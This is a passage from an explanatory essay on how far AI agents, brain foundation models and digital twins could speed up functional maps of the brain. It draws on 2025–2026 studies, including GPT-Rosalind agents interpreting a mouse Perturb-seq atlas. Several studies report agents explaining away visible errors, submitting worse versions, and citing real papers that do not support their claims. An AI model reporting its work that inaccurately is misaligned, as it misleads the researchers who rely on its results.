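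If Amodei's tenfold acceleration applied to every doubling, the 121 years would shrink to about 12. An AI would then have to invent and build a long series of new instruments, each about twice as good as the last and ready within nine months of it. We can tell little from the past rate about whether an AI could do this, because the rate depended on ingenuity, manufacturing and surgery, and nobody has measured how much each contributed.

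A functional map doesn't require recording every neuron at once. The International Brain Laboratory's map combined recordings from 139 mice, and more laboratories could have finished the same work sooner. Recording neurons simultaneously matters most for studying how distant neurons act together on a single occasion, because recordings from separate animals can't capture this.

### New regions from old data

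Dividing the brain into regions is the task where AI has recently got the most from existing measurements. In 2025, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco and the Allen Institute published CellTransformer, a neural network that does this for the mouse brain. They used existing atlases that record the positions and active genes of about nine million cells. The network learned to predict a cell's active genes from the cells around it. To do this well, it had to summarise each neighbourhood, and the researchers then grouped places with similar summaries into regions.

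The resulting map had about 1,300 regions and subregions. Many boundaries matched those that anatomists had already drawn, although the researchers had not given these to the network. Others divided areas that standard atlases treat as single regions, including parts of the midbrain. The agreement with anatomy is good evidence that the method detects something real. But the number of regions is partly the researchers' choice, because the same summaries can produce a coarser or finer map depending on how many groups they ask for.

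Finding these divisions required no further experiments on mice. They were in the atlas data from the start, but the pattern involved too many cells and genes for anyone to see by eye. This supports Mineault's argument that researchers can use a good atlas to answer questions its makers never asked. A more capable AI might find other patterns in the same nine million cells within hours.

A 2026 map of the motor cortex draws on 547 tracing experiments. In each one, researchers inject a substance that spreads along nerve fibres, then look for the places it has reached, which reveals the connections of one small spot. The map's divisions depend on comparing spots across the whole set. Laboratories have accumulated a great many such experiments, and each may hold information that becomes useful only when compared with the others. An AI that could put them all on a common scale would have a lot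 of data to compare, but it could not recover connections that no injection had traced.

Neither map shows what its regions do. Two neighbouring areas that express different genes may take part in the same behaviour, and an area with uniform gene expression may contain neurons with different jobs. Connections give a better hint, since an area that sends fibres to the spinal cord probably helps to control movement. Researchers still have to record from that area and disable it to learn which movement it helps to control and whether the animal can make that movement without it.

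Finer boundaries also create more work of that kind. The International Brain Laboratory's main analyses used 62,857 neurons from 201 regions, an average of 313 per region. Spread over the 1,300 regions in CellTransformer's map, the same neurons would average about 48 per region, too few to detect a signal that appears in only one neuron in 200. Researchers would need several times as many recordings to label these regions as reliably as the old ones.

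## What AI agents have done with brain data

Programs that trace neurons or divide the brain into regions each do one fixed task. An AI agent can carry out a series of tasks, such as reading papers, writing and running code to analyse a dataset, and suggesting what the results mean. Neuroscientists spend much of their time on this kind of work, so agents' performance gives some idea of how much of it AI can already do. However, analysing data quickly, producing a good hypothesis and making a discovery that holds up are different achievements. Researchers have timed agents' analyses and asked experts to judge their hypotheses, but they have confirmed few discoveries by agents.

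In 2024, Luo and colleagues published BrainBench, a test of whether language models can tell an original neuroscience abstract from a version with altered results. The models were right about 81 per cent of the time, compared with about 63 per cent for human experts. *BrainPilot* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) points out that predicting results is only one part of research. By 2026, researchers were testing agents on much of the rest.

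### An atlas of disabled genes

The largest of these projects used an atlas of the mouse brain. To build it, Shi, Korshunova and colleagues disabled 1,947 genes linked to disease and recorded the effects in more than 7.7 million cells, as described in *Genome-scale functional mapping of the mammalian whole brain with in vivo Perturb-seq* (2026). Their method uses CRISPR to disable different genes in different cells, so one mouse can provide evidence about many genes. Researchers then extract the cells' nuclei and read from each one which gene they had targeted and how active the other genes were. According to Orelli (2026), in *PerturbAI emerges from stealth with an atlas full of data*, the atlas needed only 74 mice. Without this method, researchers would have had to breed a separate strain for each gene.

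Losing the same gene often had different effects in different types of cell. Two genes for parts of the same receptor even had opposite effects on the activity of other genes.

The atlas is a perturbation map that shows how cells change when they lose a gene. It doesn't show what the mouse can no longer do, so its link to functions such as vision or memory is indirect. It also has few cells for each combination of gene and cell type. The atlas has about 4,000 cells per gene and covers hundreds of cell types. If there were 200 types of equal size, each combination would have about 20 cells.

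### Interpreting the atlas in 32 minutes

In October 2026, OpenAI, the biotechnology company PerturbAI and Scripps Research reported that 1,946 agents had interpreted the atlas in 32 minutes. The agents ran on GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's model for the life sciences. 凤凰网's *OpenAI联手PerturbAI* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains that the agents analysed the cells' responses, searched the scientific literature and connected the two. The system then combined their work into a map linking genes, cell responses, earlier studies and possible mechanisms.

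The researchers estimated that one person would need between several months and a year to do the same work. EconoTimes' *AI Agents Analyze Mouse-Brain Data in 32 Minutes, but Leads Need Testing* (2026) notes that they assumed a review time for each gene and paper rather than timing anyone. The estimate is plausible, since a working year of 2,000 hours would allow about an hour per gene. But a neuroscientist would more likely choose a few dozen promising genes than review them all, so the main benefit may be that the agents looked at genes nobody would have had time for.

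Much of the speed came from the number of agents. If all 1,946 worked for the full 32 minutes, they worked about 1,040 hours in total, or roughly half a working year. That is within the range estimated for one person, so each agent need not have been much faster than a human. A laboratory can get this kind of speedup without superintelligence, provided the work can be divided as easily as a list of genes.

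Making the atlas took far longer than interpreting it. PerturbAI told 凤凰网 that it generated the atlas within several months, without saying how long each step took. If "several" means four, that is about 5,500 times as long as the interpretation took. Making the atlas also took many people. The preprint has 30 authors, and PerturbAI (2026) credits the chip company NVIDIA, the Allen Institute and the sequencing company 10x Genomics with helping to generate and analyse the data.

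Part of that time was probably spent waiting for mice to grow. *In vivo multiomic Perturb-seq with enhanced nuclear gRNA capture* describes a smaller experiment of the same kind, on 16 genes. The researchers injected a virus into the brains of mouse embryos and examined the cells about five weeks later, 28 days after birth.

If the atlas took four months and a person would have needed another three to twelve to interpret it, the agents shortened the whole project from between seven and sixteen months to about four. That is 1.75 to 4 times faster, even though the interpretation alone was thousands of times faster. The true gain for this first project was smaller, because the 32 minutes do not include the time people spent building the system. The companies had been working together for about a year. They could reuse the system for the next project, but would still need to make a new atlas.

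### How good were the hypotheses?

The researchers compared the agents' reports with those of a single agent. Experts read 20 pairs of reports without knowing which system had written each one. They considered how novel each explanation was, how well the evidence supported it, whether it deserved follow-up and how confident they were in it. Of 60 judgments, 45 favoured the many-agent report, 10 favoured the single-agent report and 5 were ties.

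This is good evidence that experts prefer the reports of many agents to those of one. But both reports in each pair came from an AI, so the result doesn't show how either compares with a neuroscientist's work. The number of sources may also have impressed the experts, since a long list of papers can make a wrong explanation look well supported. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind Finds Mouse-Brain Research Leads in 32 Minutes* (2026) reports that in the largest workload, the many-agent system cited more than 700 references and the single agent cited 11.

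OpenAI had compared GPT-Rosalind with people on a different problem, predicting what a piece of RNA does from its sequence. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Rosalind*, the model's best of ten attempts ranked above the 95th percentile of human experts, based on 57 earlier scores. That task has a measurable answer, whereas an explanation of a gene's role in disease usually can't be checked until someone does the experiment.

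One of the agents' leads concerns *Dctn1*, a gene linked to Perry syndrome, a rare brain disease. In cells that lost *Dctn1*, genes for making cholesterol became more active. The agents suggested that faulty cholesterol transport might contribute to the death of neurons. The cells might instead make more cholesterol as a harmless reaction to some other damage. Researchers could test this by correcting cholesterol transport in affected mice and seeing whether their neurons survive. They have not yet reported such a test, which would probably take months.

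### A fly experiment from video to result

The atlas agents started from data that people had already measured and organised. In *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline*, Horstmann, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested agents on an earlier part of the work, turning raw recordings into a result. They used an optogenetics experiment in which researchers film fruit flies walking. The final question was whether switching on chosen neurons changes how long each foot stays on the ground.

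An agent had to complete seven stages to answer the question. The researchers gave four combinations of model and agent software three attempts at each stage. An attempt passed if its results were close enough to experts' labels or to the output of software that scientists already trust.

| Stage | Time a scientist needs to build it | Result when agents did it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Follow each fly's body through the video | Days to months | No passes in 12 attempts |
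| Put the paths on a common scale | Hours to days | Mostly passed, except one combination |
| Locate 21 points on each fly's body | Days to months | Mostly passed, except one combination |
| Calculate features such as speed | Hours to days | Nearly all passed |
| Recognise when a fly is walking | Days to months | Nearly all passed |
| Detect when each leg leaves the ground | Days | 2 passes in 12 attempts |
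| Compare groups of flies statistically | Hours | Passed with Claude Opus 4.6, mixed with GPT-5.4 |

Some of these successes would save a lot of time. The agents needed no instructions about the anatomy of a fly's leg, and at two stages some of their programs equalled or beat the scientists' own. While preparing the test, the researchers also found errors in published, human-written reference software that peer review had missed.

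The agents failed when they had to do all seven stages. They received instructions for every stage in six attempts, and only the data and the goal in another six. No attempt produced a correct final analysis, and across all 12 the agents found only 1 of 48 significant effects on walking.

Errors would build up in any long analysis. An agent with a 90 per cent chance of getting each stage right would complete all seven only 48 per cent of the time. But the agents also did worse on individual stages in the full analysis than when they tackled those stages separately. They trained simpler models, left out useful steps and submitted files in the wrong format. Given correct results for the first six stages, agents passed the last one in three of six attempts, which suggests that poor earlier work caused much but not all of the failure.

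The agents did best when they had a score to improve. On the body-point stage, they could compare each new program with labelled examples, and in 9 of the 11 attempts where they made several versions, they submitted the best one. For tracking whole flies, they had no labels, so they had to judge the results themselves. In 6 of the 8 attempts where they made several versions, they submitted one that was worse than an earlier version, and in 4 it was worse than their first. They often looked at images of the tracking but missed the errors or explained them away. One submitted program placed every detected fly slightly out of position, an error a person would have noticed at once.

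Four times, an agent also stopped a program because it had overestimated the program's running time by a factor of 13 to 42. Twice, an agent accidentally shut itself down.

Newer models have replaced Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, so these scores show what agents could do early in 2026 and are weak evidence of what a superintelligent AI could do. The agents' judgement was weaker than their programming, which is a more useful finding than the scores. People had divided the problem into stages, written the instructions and decided what counted as correct. When agents had to choose the stages themselves, they often merged several or replaced them with cruder methods.

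### Agents with rules and auditors

One way to make up for a model's poor judgement is to build expert knowledge into the software around it. *Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called Brain Researcher that does this for human brain scans. The team includes Russell Poldrack, who warned against careless reverse inference two decades earlier. The user specifies the question, the acceptable analyses and the checks a result must pass. The system connects the agent to tools and evidence, and records each decision so that others can inspect it.

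The team tested seven leading models with and without the system. The first three rows below come from 60 requests for an analysis, and the last row comes from 50 questions that the agents had to answer with evidence.

| Measure | Without Brain Researcher | With Brain Researcher |
|---|---|---|
| First choice of analysis tool was correct | 23.3% | 93.6% |
| First step covered the abilities the task needed | 49.8% | 94.5% |
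| Plan was complete enough for another program to run | 47.4% | 76.1% |
| Claims had a source that existed and supported them | 4.6% | 22.0% |

The improvement in choosing tools may be somewhat exaggerated, because one of the paper's authors helped decide the correct answers and may have described them in terms the system already used. The result for sources is more worrying, because even with help, agents failed to support almost four claims in five. They rarely invented papers. Of the failed citations that all three AI judges examined, 65 per cent led to a real paper on a different point and 28 per cent to one that supported only part of the claim. A reader who checked only that each paper existed would miss nearly all of these errors.

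Chen and colleagues also used the system on real research questions, including whether people with schizophrenia differ from others more in the connections between large brain networks than in the connections within them. Two areas are considered connected if their activity rises and falls together. Using scans from 363 people, the agents ran 480 versions of the analysis, each with a defensible combination of methods.

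A server fault had handed the job to a general-purpose agent that counted any significant difference as support for the hypothesis, even one in the opposite direction. As a result, nearly every version seemed at first to support it. The automatic review missed the error, but a person found it by reading the code and looking at the results. After the correction, 12 of 24 distinct comparisons supported the hypothesis. These included every comparison that used either of two ways of measuring connections, and none that used the other two. The team concluded that the finding depends on the measure, and added a check for the direction of an effect.

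The system ran 480 analyses, which few people would have the patience to do, and the final answer is more informative than any one of them. But if a person had not read the code, the system would have produced a false result that appeared to have survived 480 tests. A superintelligent AI would presumably notice a reversed sign. Until AI is that reliable, people will have to spend some of the time it saves checking its work.

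The system was suitably cautious in two other cases. It found no reliable link between brain connections and behaviour in scans from a study of cocaine addiction, and recorded that result instead of searching until something looked significant. It also did not treat a pattern in 21 studies of culture and social thinking as established, because the groups were too small.

BrainPilot, the system built by Li and colleagues, divides the work among six agents. A principal investigator agent assigns tasks to a librarian, an experimentalist, an engineer and a writer, and an auditor then checks the draft. The agents can consult 7,233 books and papers and 72 sets of instructions for particular methods. In tests that included three tasks from an existing exam for agents and four new ones, BrainPilot with an open-source model performed about as well as a leading agent system and cost less. Seven tasks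 are too few to show how well BrainPilot would do across neuroscience.

The auditor checks only whether the project's files support each number, file and citation, then marks the claim as confirmed, unverified or disputed. This should catch invented results, but it would be less likely to catch an error like the reversed sign, because the wrong number would be in the files.

Li and colleagues argue that general-purpose models will remain poor substitutes for specialists because laboratories rarely publish their rules of thumb. Joy Jiao, who leads OpenAI's life-science research, described a similar gap in *Decoding Biological Intelligence*, a recorded OpenAI discussion from April 2026. She compared the model to a first-year graduate student who can run a standard analysis but lacks the unwritten knowledge that comes with a doctorate. OpenAI wants to train its Rosalind models to have that knowledge.

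### An equation for visual neurons

Agents have come closest to making a discovery on problems where a computer can score every attempt. The Transmitter's *How to collaborate with AI* describes one such case from a vision laboratory. Neurons in a mouse's visual cortex respond most strongly to lines at a preferred angle, and less strongly as the angle moves away from it. Researchers usually model this response with a Gaussian, a smooth bump-shaped curve. It fits single neurons fairly well, but it predicts that the population's activity varies in fewer independent ways than recordings show.

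The researchers used a language model to write short programs that predicted a neuron's response. Another program scored each attempt against real recordings. The model then received earlier attempts, their scores and graphs of their errors, and tried to improve on them. The search covered a few hundred equations in 45 minutes and cost $8.25.

The main change it found was small. A Gaussian contains an exponent of 2, and the model replaced this with a number that could vary from neuron to neuron. In simplified form, the response at an angle *x* from the preferred one is

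r(x) = exp(−(|x|/σ)^p)

where σ sets the width of the bump and p is the new exponent. When p is below 1, the curve has a sharp peak. For example, at a tenth of σ from the peak, the response has fallen by 1 per cent if p = 2 but by 15 per cent if p = 0.8. Sharp peaks let the population distinguish very similar angles in many more ways, and with the new equation the predicted activity matched the recordings almost perfectly.

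This is better evidence of a discovery than the experts' preferences in the atlas study. The scoring program rewarded a good fit to single neurons, so the match to the whole population was an independent check. The researchers already knew that a population code of this kind requires peaks that are not perfectly smooth, but they had not given the model this information. They could also explain mathematically why the equation works, and they later found similar coding in the cells that track which way an animal is facing.

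Still, people had done much of the thinking. They noticed the puzzle, chose and prepared the data, decided how to score an equation and recognised why the answer mattered. The Transmitter describes the AI's part as "relentless, moderately clever trial-and-error". The equation was already common in other sciences, and the researchers wondered why they had not thought of it themselves. This fits Amodei's view that many discoveries only require someone to see the right connection. The discovery also needed no new experiment, because the recordings already contained the sharp peaks.

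Aygün and colleagues at Google have used a similar approach on a wider range of problems. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software*, first released in 2025, describes a language model that repeatedly rewrites programs while a search method concentrates on the most promising versions. One of its programs made the best predictions to date of the activity of neurons in zebrafish. People again supplied the recordings and the score. This result is more limited than the equation, because a program can predict activity well without explaining it.

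### From leads to confirmed discoveries

Some discoveries can be checked against data that the AI has not seen. In *An open agentic AI co-scientist for clinical and biomedical discovery*, Roberts, Abrams and colleagues (2026) tested their agent, OpenScientist, on five biomedical problems. It built a model that used proteins in blood to predict how long people would live, and the model also worked on a group whose data the researchers had kept hidden. The agent took minutes to do analyses that the researchers estimate would take people months. It also proposed how tau, a protein that builds up in Alzheimer's disease, might affect the acidity of the compartments where cells break down waste. Unlike the survival prediction, this proposal has to be tested with experiments on cells or animals.

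A functional map consists largely of claims about causes, so most of an agent's ideas about it would need that sort of test. Agents can produce such ideas far faster than laboratories can test them. If the atlas yielded one lead for each of its 1,947 genes and a laboratory could test 20 a year, testing them all would take about 97 years. A hundred laboratories could do it in one year, but they would have to give up much of their other work.

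The agents would therefore help most if they could tell which leads to test first. Suppose 100 of the 1,947 were correct. Testing twenty at random would find about one correct lead, whereas testing twenty chosen by a ranking that was right half the time would find ten, with the same number of mice. The 60 expert judgments don't show whether the agents' ranking is close to that good. To find out, laboratories would have to test some leads that the agents rated highly and some that they rated poorly, without knowing which were which, and count how many of each were correct.

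## Whether models of the brain can replace experiments

AI agents can already suggest more explanations than laboratories have time to test. If a computer model responded as a brain does, an AI could test those explanations in software, running millions of experiments while a laboratory ran one. Mineault's plan relies on digital twins for this. Researchers are also building brain foundation models, large neural networks that learn from many brain recordings to predict activity in new conditions. The best of these models predict responses to new sights and sounds fairly well. It is much less clear whether they can predict the effects of silencing part of the brain, the kind of experiment that a functional map mainly depends on.

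### How a model learns to predict a brain's responses

Many of these models start from a neural network that engineers built for something else. Dan Yamins, a Stanford neuroscientist, told Weiler in *Building AI simulations of the human brain* that networks trained only to recognise objects predict the responses of visual neurons surprisingly well. He thinks there may be few good ways to do the tasks brains do, so engineers and evolution arrived at similar ones. Training a network directly on brain recordings should make it match the brain more closely, but researchers used to have too few recordings to try.

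Meta's TRIBE v2, a foundation model of the human brain, shows how the method works (d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues, 2026, *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience*). The researchers began with fMRI scans of volunteers who had watched films or listened to stories. They used three existing AI models to convert the same films and stories into features, which are lists of numbers describing the pictures, sounds and words. They then trained a new network to predict the scan from 100 seconds of features, second by second, at 20,484 points on the cortex, and tested it on films and stories not used in training.

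The last layer of the network has separate settings for each volunteer, because no two brains respond in quite the same way. It also has a general setting that predicts the average response of people who weren't in the training data. Computing the features took a day on 128 graphics chips and training took another day on one, far less time than collecting the scans.

### What the score measures

The usual score is the correlation between predicted and recorded activity. If x is the prediction at each moment, y is the recording, and x̄ and ȳ are their averages, then

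r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²]

A score of 1 means that the two rise and fall in perfect proportion, and 0 means that they have no linear relation.

Even a perfect model would score below 1, because a brain never responds in exactly the same way twice and the instruments add errors of their own. The best score that noisy data allow is the noise ceiling. If S is the variance of the repeatable part of the response, N is the variance of the noise in one recording, and researchers average n recordings of the same stimulus, the ceiling is

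r_max = √[S / (S + N/n)]

Suppose the noise has three times the variance of the repeatable response. The ceiling is then 0.5 for a single recording and 0.88 for an average of ten. A model that scored 0.40 against the single recording would score 0.70 against the average. Dividing each score by its ceiling gives 0.8 in both cases, which is a fairer measure of the model.

Scores from different studies are therefore hard to compare. TRIBE v2's scores are plain correlations, while the scores for the mouse model described below are fractions of the ceiling.

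A model can also score well for reasons unrelated to brain activity. Scanner signals drift slowly over a session, and d'Ascoli and colleagues found that their network could use this drift to raise its score in regions that are otherwise hard to predict. They removed the drift from the data, which lowered the scores but made them more meaningful.

### TRIBE v2 on new people and old experiments

d'Ascoli and colleagues trained TRIBE v2 on 451.6 hours of scans from only 25 people, then tested it on 695 people from four other studies. It did best on scans of 176 people who had watched films in an unusually powerful scanner. Its predictions had a correlation of nearly 0.4 with the group's average response, about twice the figure for the median participant's own scan.

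That comparison makes the model look somewhat better than it is, because one person's scan is very noisy and the model's prediction has no scanner noise. A correlation of 0.4 corresponds to only about 16 per cent of the variation in the average response. Averaging so many people removes much of the noise, so the model probably still misses a good deal of what their brains have in common.

The model can also adapt to one person. After further training on up to an hour of someone's scans, its scores for that person were two to four times those of a simpler model trained only on those scans.

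The researchers also repeated some classic experiments in software. They gave TRIBE v2 pictures and sentences from a project that had run the same tests on volunteers, then compared the predicted maps with the measured ones. The model predicted responses to faces, places, bodies and written characters in the areas that decades of scanning had linked to them. It also predicted that speech would activate the language network more than other sounds would, and that sentences would activate the left side of the brain more strongly than word lists.

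The model did not simply copy these results from its training data, which consisted of natural films, stories and short clips. *Boosting Brain-to-Image Decoding with TRIBE v2 Data Augmentation* (2026), which used the model to generate artificial scans, notes that still pictures are well outside the model's training range. But the researchers knew the right answers before they began. A harder test would be to publish a surprising prediction and then scan people to check it.

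In *Can a Neural Encoding Model Replicate an fMRI Visualization Study?*, Nasirzadeh Orang and While (2026), who are outside Meta, tested whether TRIBE v2 could reproduce the results of an earlier study of how people's brains respond to bubble charts and three-dimensional surface charts. The model got the direction of 11 of 14 effects right, mostly in visual areas. If the effects were independent, guessing would get at least 11 right about 3 per cent of the time. This is encouraging for charts like these, which few films contain, but a researcher who relied on the model would have been wrong about three effects without knowing which.

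The model's scores are two to three times lower below the cortex, including in the amygdala, the hippocampus and the thalamus. The model also has no input for touch, smell or balance, and it treats the brain as a passive observer that never decides or acts. Meta's *Introducing TRIBE v2* (2026) promises that researchers can test theories "without requiring human subjects". For now, that claim is reasonable for choosing which pictures to use in a scanning study, but too strong for testing most theories about what a brain region does.

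### A mouse's visual cortex in software

In *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025) describe a digital twin of the mouse visual cortex that learned from mice watching action films and predicts the activity of single neurons. They used calcium imaging to record about 135,000 neurons in 14 mice, and trained the model's shared core on more than 900 minutes of recordings from eight of the mice. Other parts of the model correct for where a mouse is looking, whether it is running and how wide its pupils are. A final part converts the core's features into a prediction for each neuron.

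The shared core makes it much quicker to model another mouse. The researchers kept the core fixed and fitted only the other parts to four new animals. With less than 30 minutes of film, the median neuron in every mouse scored above 0.65 of the noise ceiling, whereas models trained from scratch on one mouse needed more than an hour. One explanation, from The Transmitter's *Why neural foundation models work*, is that animals doing similar things produce similar patterns of activity across large groups of neurons, so much of what a model learns from one animal applies to the next.

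The twin also predicted responses to kinds of stimulus it was not trained on, including still images, flashing dots and drifting stripes. For the stripes, 16 minutes of recordings from a new mouse watching film were enough for the predictions to exceed 0.55 of the ceiling.

Wang and colleagues then tested whether they could use the twin to measure each neuron's preferences. They showed moving patterns to three living mice and their twins, and compared about 30,000 neurons. For the 11 per cent with the strongest preference for lines at a particular angle, the twin's estimate of that angle differed from the measured one by a median of 4 degrees. For a broader group, 43 per cent of the neurons, the median difference was 7 degrees. Random guesses would be off by a median of 45 degrees. The remaining neurons had weaker preferences, which are harder to measure in either the mouse or the twin.

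*Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex* has since reported that the twin's estimate of the spot on the screen that a neuron responds to tends to be closer to the centre than the traditional method's estimate. When the researchers applied the traditional method to the twin's responses, the results agreed well with those from the real neurons. The discrepancy therefore came from how they read the location out of the model, and they found it only because they had real measurements for comparison.

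A digital twin is most useful when an experiment would need more images than a mouse could watch. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* describes screening more than a million images for each neuron. At one image a second, that would take 278 hours in a living animal, but a recording session lasts about one hour. The researchers acknowledge that their conclusions rely heavily on the model, but they cite earlier studies in which recordings from living animals confirmed a model's predictions of which image would excite a neuron most.

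Researchers can keep using the twin after the mouse has died. In the project that mapped a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex, they recorded the neurons first and then sliced up the brain. Anyone can still show the twin a new film and compare the responses it predicts with the mouse's wiring.

### Stanford's plan for a human model

On 2 November 2026, Stanford University announced a much larger attempt to model the human brain. According to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), the team plans to collect about 14,000 hours of recordings from roughly 100 people over five years. Each person would provide about 140 hours, twice as much as the most heavily scanned people in TRIBE v2's training data did. Private donors are funding the project, and Stanford has not disclosed the amount.

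The Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) describes plans to record brain activity with two instruments. A high-field fMRI scanner locates activity to within about a millimetre, but is slow. A wearable helmet detects the magnetic fields that neurons produce, which shows timing to the millisecond but only a rough location. The project has ten campaigns, each covering a different area of mental life. In the first, volunteers will watch and listen to natural scenes, direct their attention, make memory judgements and describe what they experienced. This should partly correct TRIBE v2's treatment of people as passive observers. The team also plans to test the model on data from other laboratories and compare it with simpler models.

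More data will probably help. TRIBE v2's accuracy rose by a similar amount each time its training data doubled, with no sign of levelling off. Stanford's 14,000 hours would be 31 times TRIBE v2's training set, or about five more doublings. But those hours will be split between two instruments, and each further gain of the same size requires twice as much new scanning as the one before.

The Transmitter reports doubts about whether the project is feasible and how useful it would be to science. Neuroscientists also disagree about the approach, in which several teams are investing tens of millions of dollars. *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (The Transmitter, 2026) reports that Bing Wen Brunton and Patrick Mineault have debated in a journal whether models that predict brain activity will also explain it, and whether that would require modelling the body too.

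Ruohan Zhang of the University of Warwick questions the name "digital twin", arguing that a true one must represent a particular person and stay connected to that person's brain through new data. By that definition, the difficulty is observing enough of a living brain, however many neurons a computer can simulate. Yamins, one of the project's researchers, had described a more modest aim in 2025, to model how human brains in general process information rather than to copy any individual's brain. He said it remained to be seen whether such a model could predict a brain's response to any situation.

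A superintelligent AI could design and train the model quickly, but it would need the recordings first. More money could speed up the recording. If each volunteer spent two hours a day in the instruments, 140 hours would take ten weeks, so with enough equipment all 100 people could finish within a few months. The project also needs permission to begin. On 11 November, Chan (2026) reported in *University launches project to develop predictive models of the brain* that the team was still waiting for an ethics board to let it recruit anyone.

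### Can a model fill in what nobody measured?

An AI would need fewer recordings if it could infer the missing ones from those it had. A group at the University of Southern California has tried this with maps of nerve fibres, which are made from brain scans of living people and show large bundles of fibres, not single neurons or synapses. The maps have gaps because some regions are hard to scan. *Stevens INI researchers use generative AI to fill gaps in brain wiring* (Keck School of Medicine, 2026) reports that the group tested a generative model on scans from nearly 2,000 adults. The model reconstructed fibre information in two of the difficult regions and produced more complete maps of a major pathway for movement.

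Filling gaps like this is possible because human brains resemble one another. If the visible parts of a bundle almost always imply the same course through the gap, a model can learn the rule. The method is least reliable for unusual brains. Suppose a bundle takes the usual route in 95 people out of 100, and nothing in the rest of the scan distinguishes the other five. A model that always draws the usual route will be 95 per cent accurate but will get all five unusual cases wrong, and those are the cases a surgeon would most need to know about.

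The mouse twin provides another test of how much one kind of data reveals about another. Wang and colleagues used the twin's predictions of each neuron's responses to films to identify which of 11 shape-based types the neuron belonged to. They were right 32 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for guessing. Responses therefore contain information about anatomy, but far too little to replace microscopy.

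Stanford's team proposes that a model made to match data from both instruments, as well as people's behaviour, will reveal brain activity in finer detail than either instrument can. The team hopes this detail will rival recordings from electrodes inside the brain. Nobody has tested the proposal yet. Each point in a brain scan combines the activity of so many neurons that many firing patterns would produce the same reading. The extra detail would therefore have to come from regularities the model had learned elsewhere, and researchers could check it only in people who already had electrodes implanted for medical reasons.

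### Two circuits with identical recordings

Better instruments may solve the problem of missing detail, but a harder problem would remain even if researchers recorded every neuron perfectly while an animal watched films.

Imagine two neurons, A and B, in an animal that sees flashes of light. A fires one moment after each flash, and B fires two moments after it. Perhaps A drives B. Or perhaps a slower fibre carries the signal from the eye directly to B, and A has no influence on it. We can describe both circuits, and any mixture of them, with

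A(t) = L(t − 1)

B(t) = w × A(t − 1) + (1 − w) × L(t − 2)

L is the light and w is the share of B's input that comes from A. Since A(t − 1) equals L(t − 2), the second equation reduces to B(t) = L(t − 2) for every value of w. Circuits with different values of w therefore behave differently only when someone silences A.

| Circuit | B's response to a flash | B's response with A silenced |
|---|---|---|
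| A drives B (w = 1) | 1 | 0 |
| Half and half (w = 0.5) | 1 | 0.5 |
| A has no effect on B (w = 0) | 1 | 1 |

A model with any value of w would predict the ordinary recordings perfectly. Neither a million more flashes nor a more intelligent analyst would help to choose between these models, but silencing A once would identify the right one. Real neurons sometimes fire at random, which provides some extra clues. If stray spikes in A tended to precede spikes in B, we might suspect that A drives B, but a third, unrecorded neuron could be driving both.

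Neither TRIBE v2 nor the mouse twin contains a w. Both calculate the activity of each region or neuron from the stimulus through a shared set of features, and the predicted regions or neurons do not send signals to one another. Deleting one prediction therefore leaves the others unchanged, as if w were always 0. Researchers could add connections, but would then have to find their strengths.

Researchers have found the same problem in systems where they know the right answer. *Identifying Neural Dynamics Using Nonlinear Interventional State Space Models* (2026) compared models of hidden activity trained with and without data from perturbations. Only a nonlinear model trained with perturbation data recovered the true course of the activity. *Retracing Hodgkin and Huxley* (2026) used the standard equations for how ion channels produce a spike. Some of its models reconstructed a hidden state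 of the channels, explaining more than 99 per cent of the variation, but got the rules for how the neuron changes from moment to moment badly wrong.

A model with the correct circuit can also predict poorly. *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026) used a simulated zebrafish, whose circuit the researchers knew because they were simulating it. A model with the correct circuit but no visual input predicted that activity would die away. In the full simulation the fish was constantly seeing something, so a crude rule that activity simply continues predicted better, and choosing the model with the best score would have meant rejecting the correct circuit.

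Such errors are hardest to notice in brain regions whose function is still unknown, which is also where they matter most. An essay in The Transmitter describes an error that a hidden correlation caused in a model of the auditory cortex. The researchers caught it only because they already understood that area fairly well.

### Which experiments a model could spare

Researchers can already use models for much of the searching that comes before an experiment. A laboratory can use a digital twin to choose the ten most informative images out of a million, or use TRIBE v2 to drop a scanning design that is unlikely to show anything. Andreas Tolias, who led the work on the mouse twin, told Stanford Medicine (2025) that an accurate model lets researchers run many more experiments on it and then test the most promising in a real brain. The twin could also replace some routine measurements of the visual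 neurons it predicts well, such as which angle of line each neuron responds to most strongly.

Training on films gives a model no direct evidence about experiments that silence neurons, give drugs or follow an animal as it learns. TRIBE v2 learned from healthy adults, so its training data provide no direct evidence about disease either. Yet these are among the uses people most want. Yamins hopes that a human model will predict the effects of psychiatric drugs and show doctors where to aim magnetic pulses to treat depression. Stanford's project also aims to predict the effects of perturbations, but its first campaign, as the institute describes it, only records people as they watch, listen and respond.

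A different type of model might predict the effects of drugs better. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) recommends models that represent receptors and connections explicitly, so that a drug's effect on a receptor changes activity throughout the simulated brain. These models often predict recordings less accurately, and several different settings may still fit the data. The paper suggests combining the two types and testing the learned part separately.

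How much time a digital twin saves depends on the mix of experiments. Suppose a laboratory plans 100 equally long experiments on the visual cortex, 60 to measure responses to new images and 40 to silence neurons. If a twin replaces the 60 but the laboratory repeats six of them in living mice as a check, 46 experiments remain and the programme runs about 2.2 times as fast. With a perfect twin and no checks, it would run 2.5 times as fast.

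To go beyond that, an AI would have to train models on perturbations as well, and choosing them well could greatly reduce the number needed. In a circuit whose neurons only added up their inputs, stimulating each neuron once while recording all the others would reveal every connection. For the worm, that means about 300 experiments, compared with 44,850 to test every pair. Real neurons have thresholds and change their behaviour with the animal's state, so 300 would be too few, but a model might still predict the results for most pairs from a small sample of them.

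Researchers can use optogenetics to collect such a sample in mice and flies, but not in people. A mouse model could fill gaps in a human model where the two brains work alike, but mice are little help with language.

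## How quickly new measurements could be made

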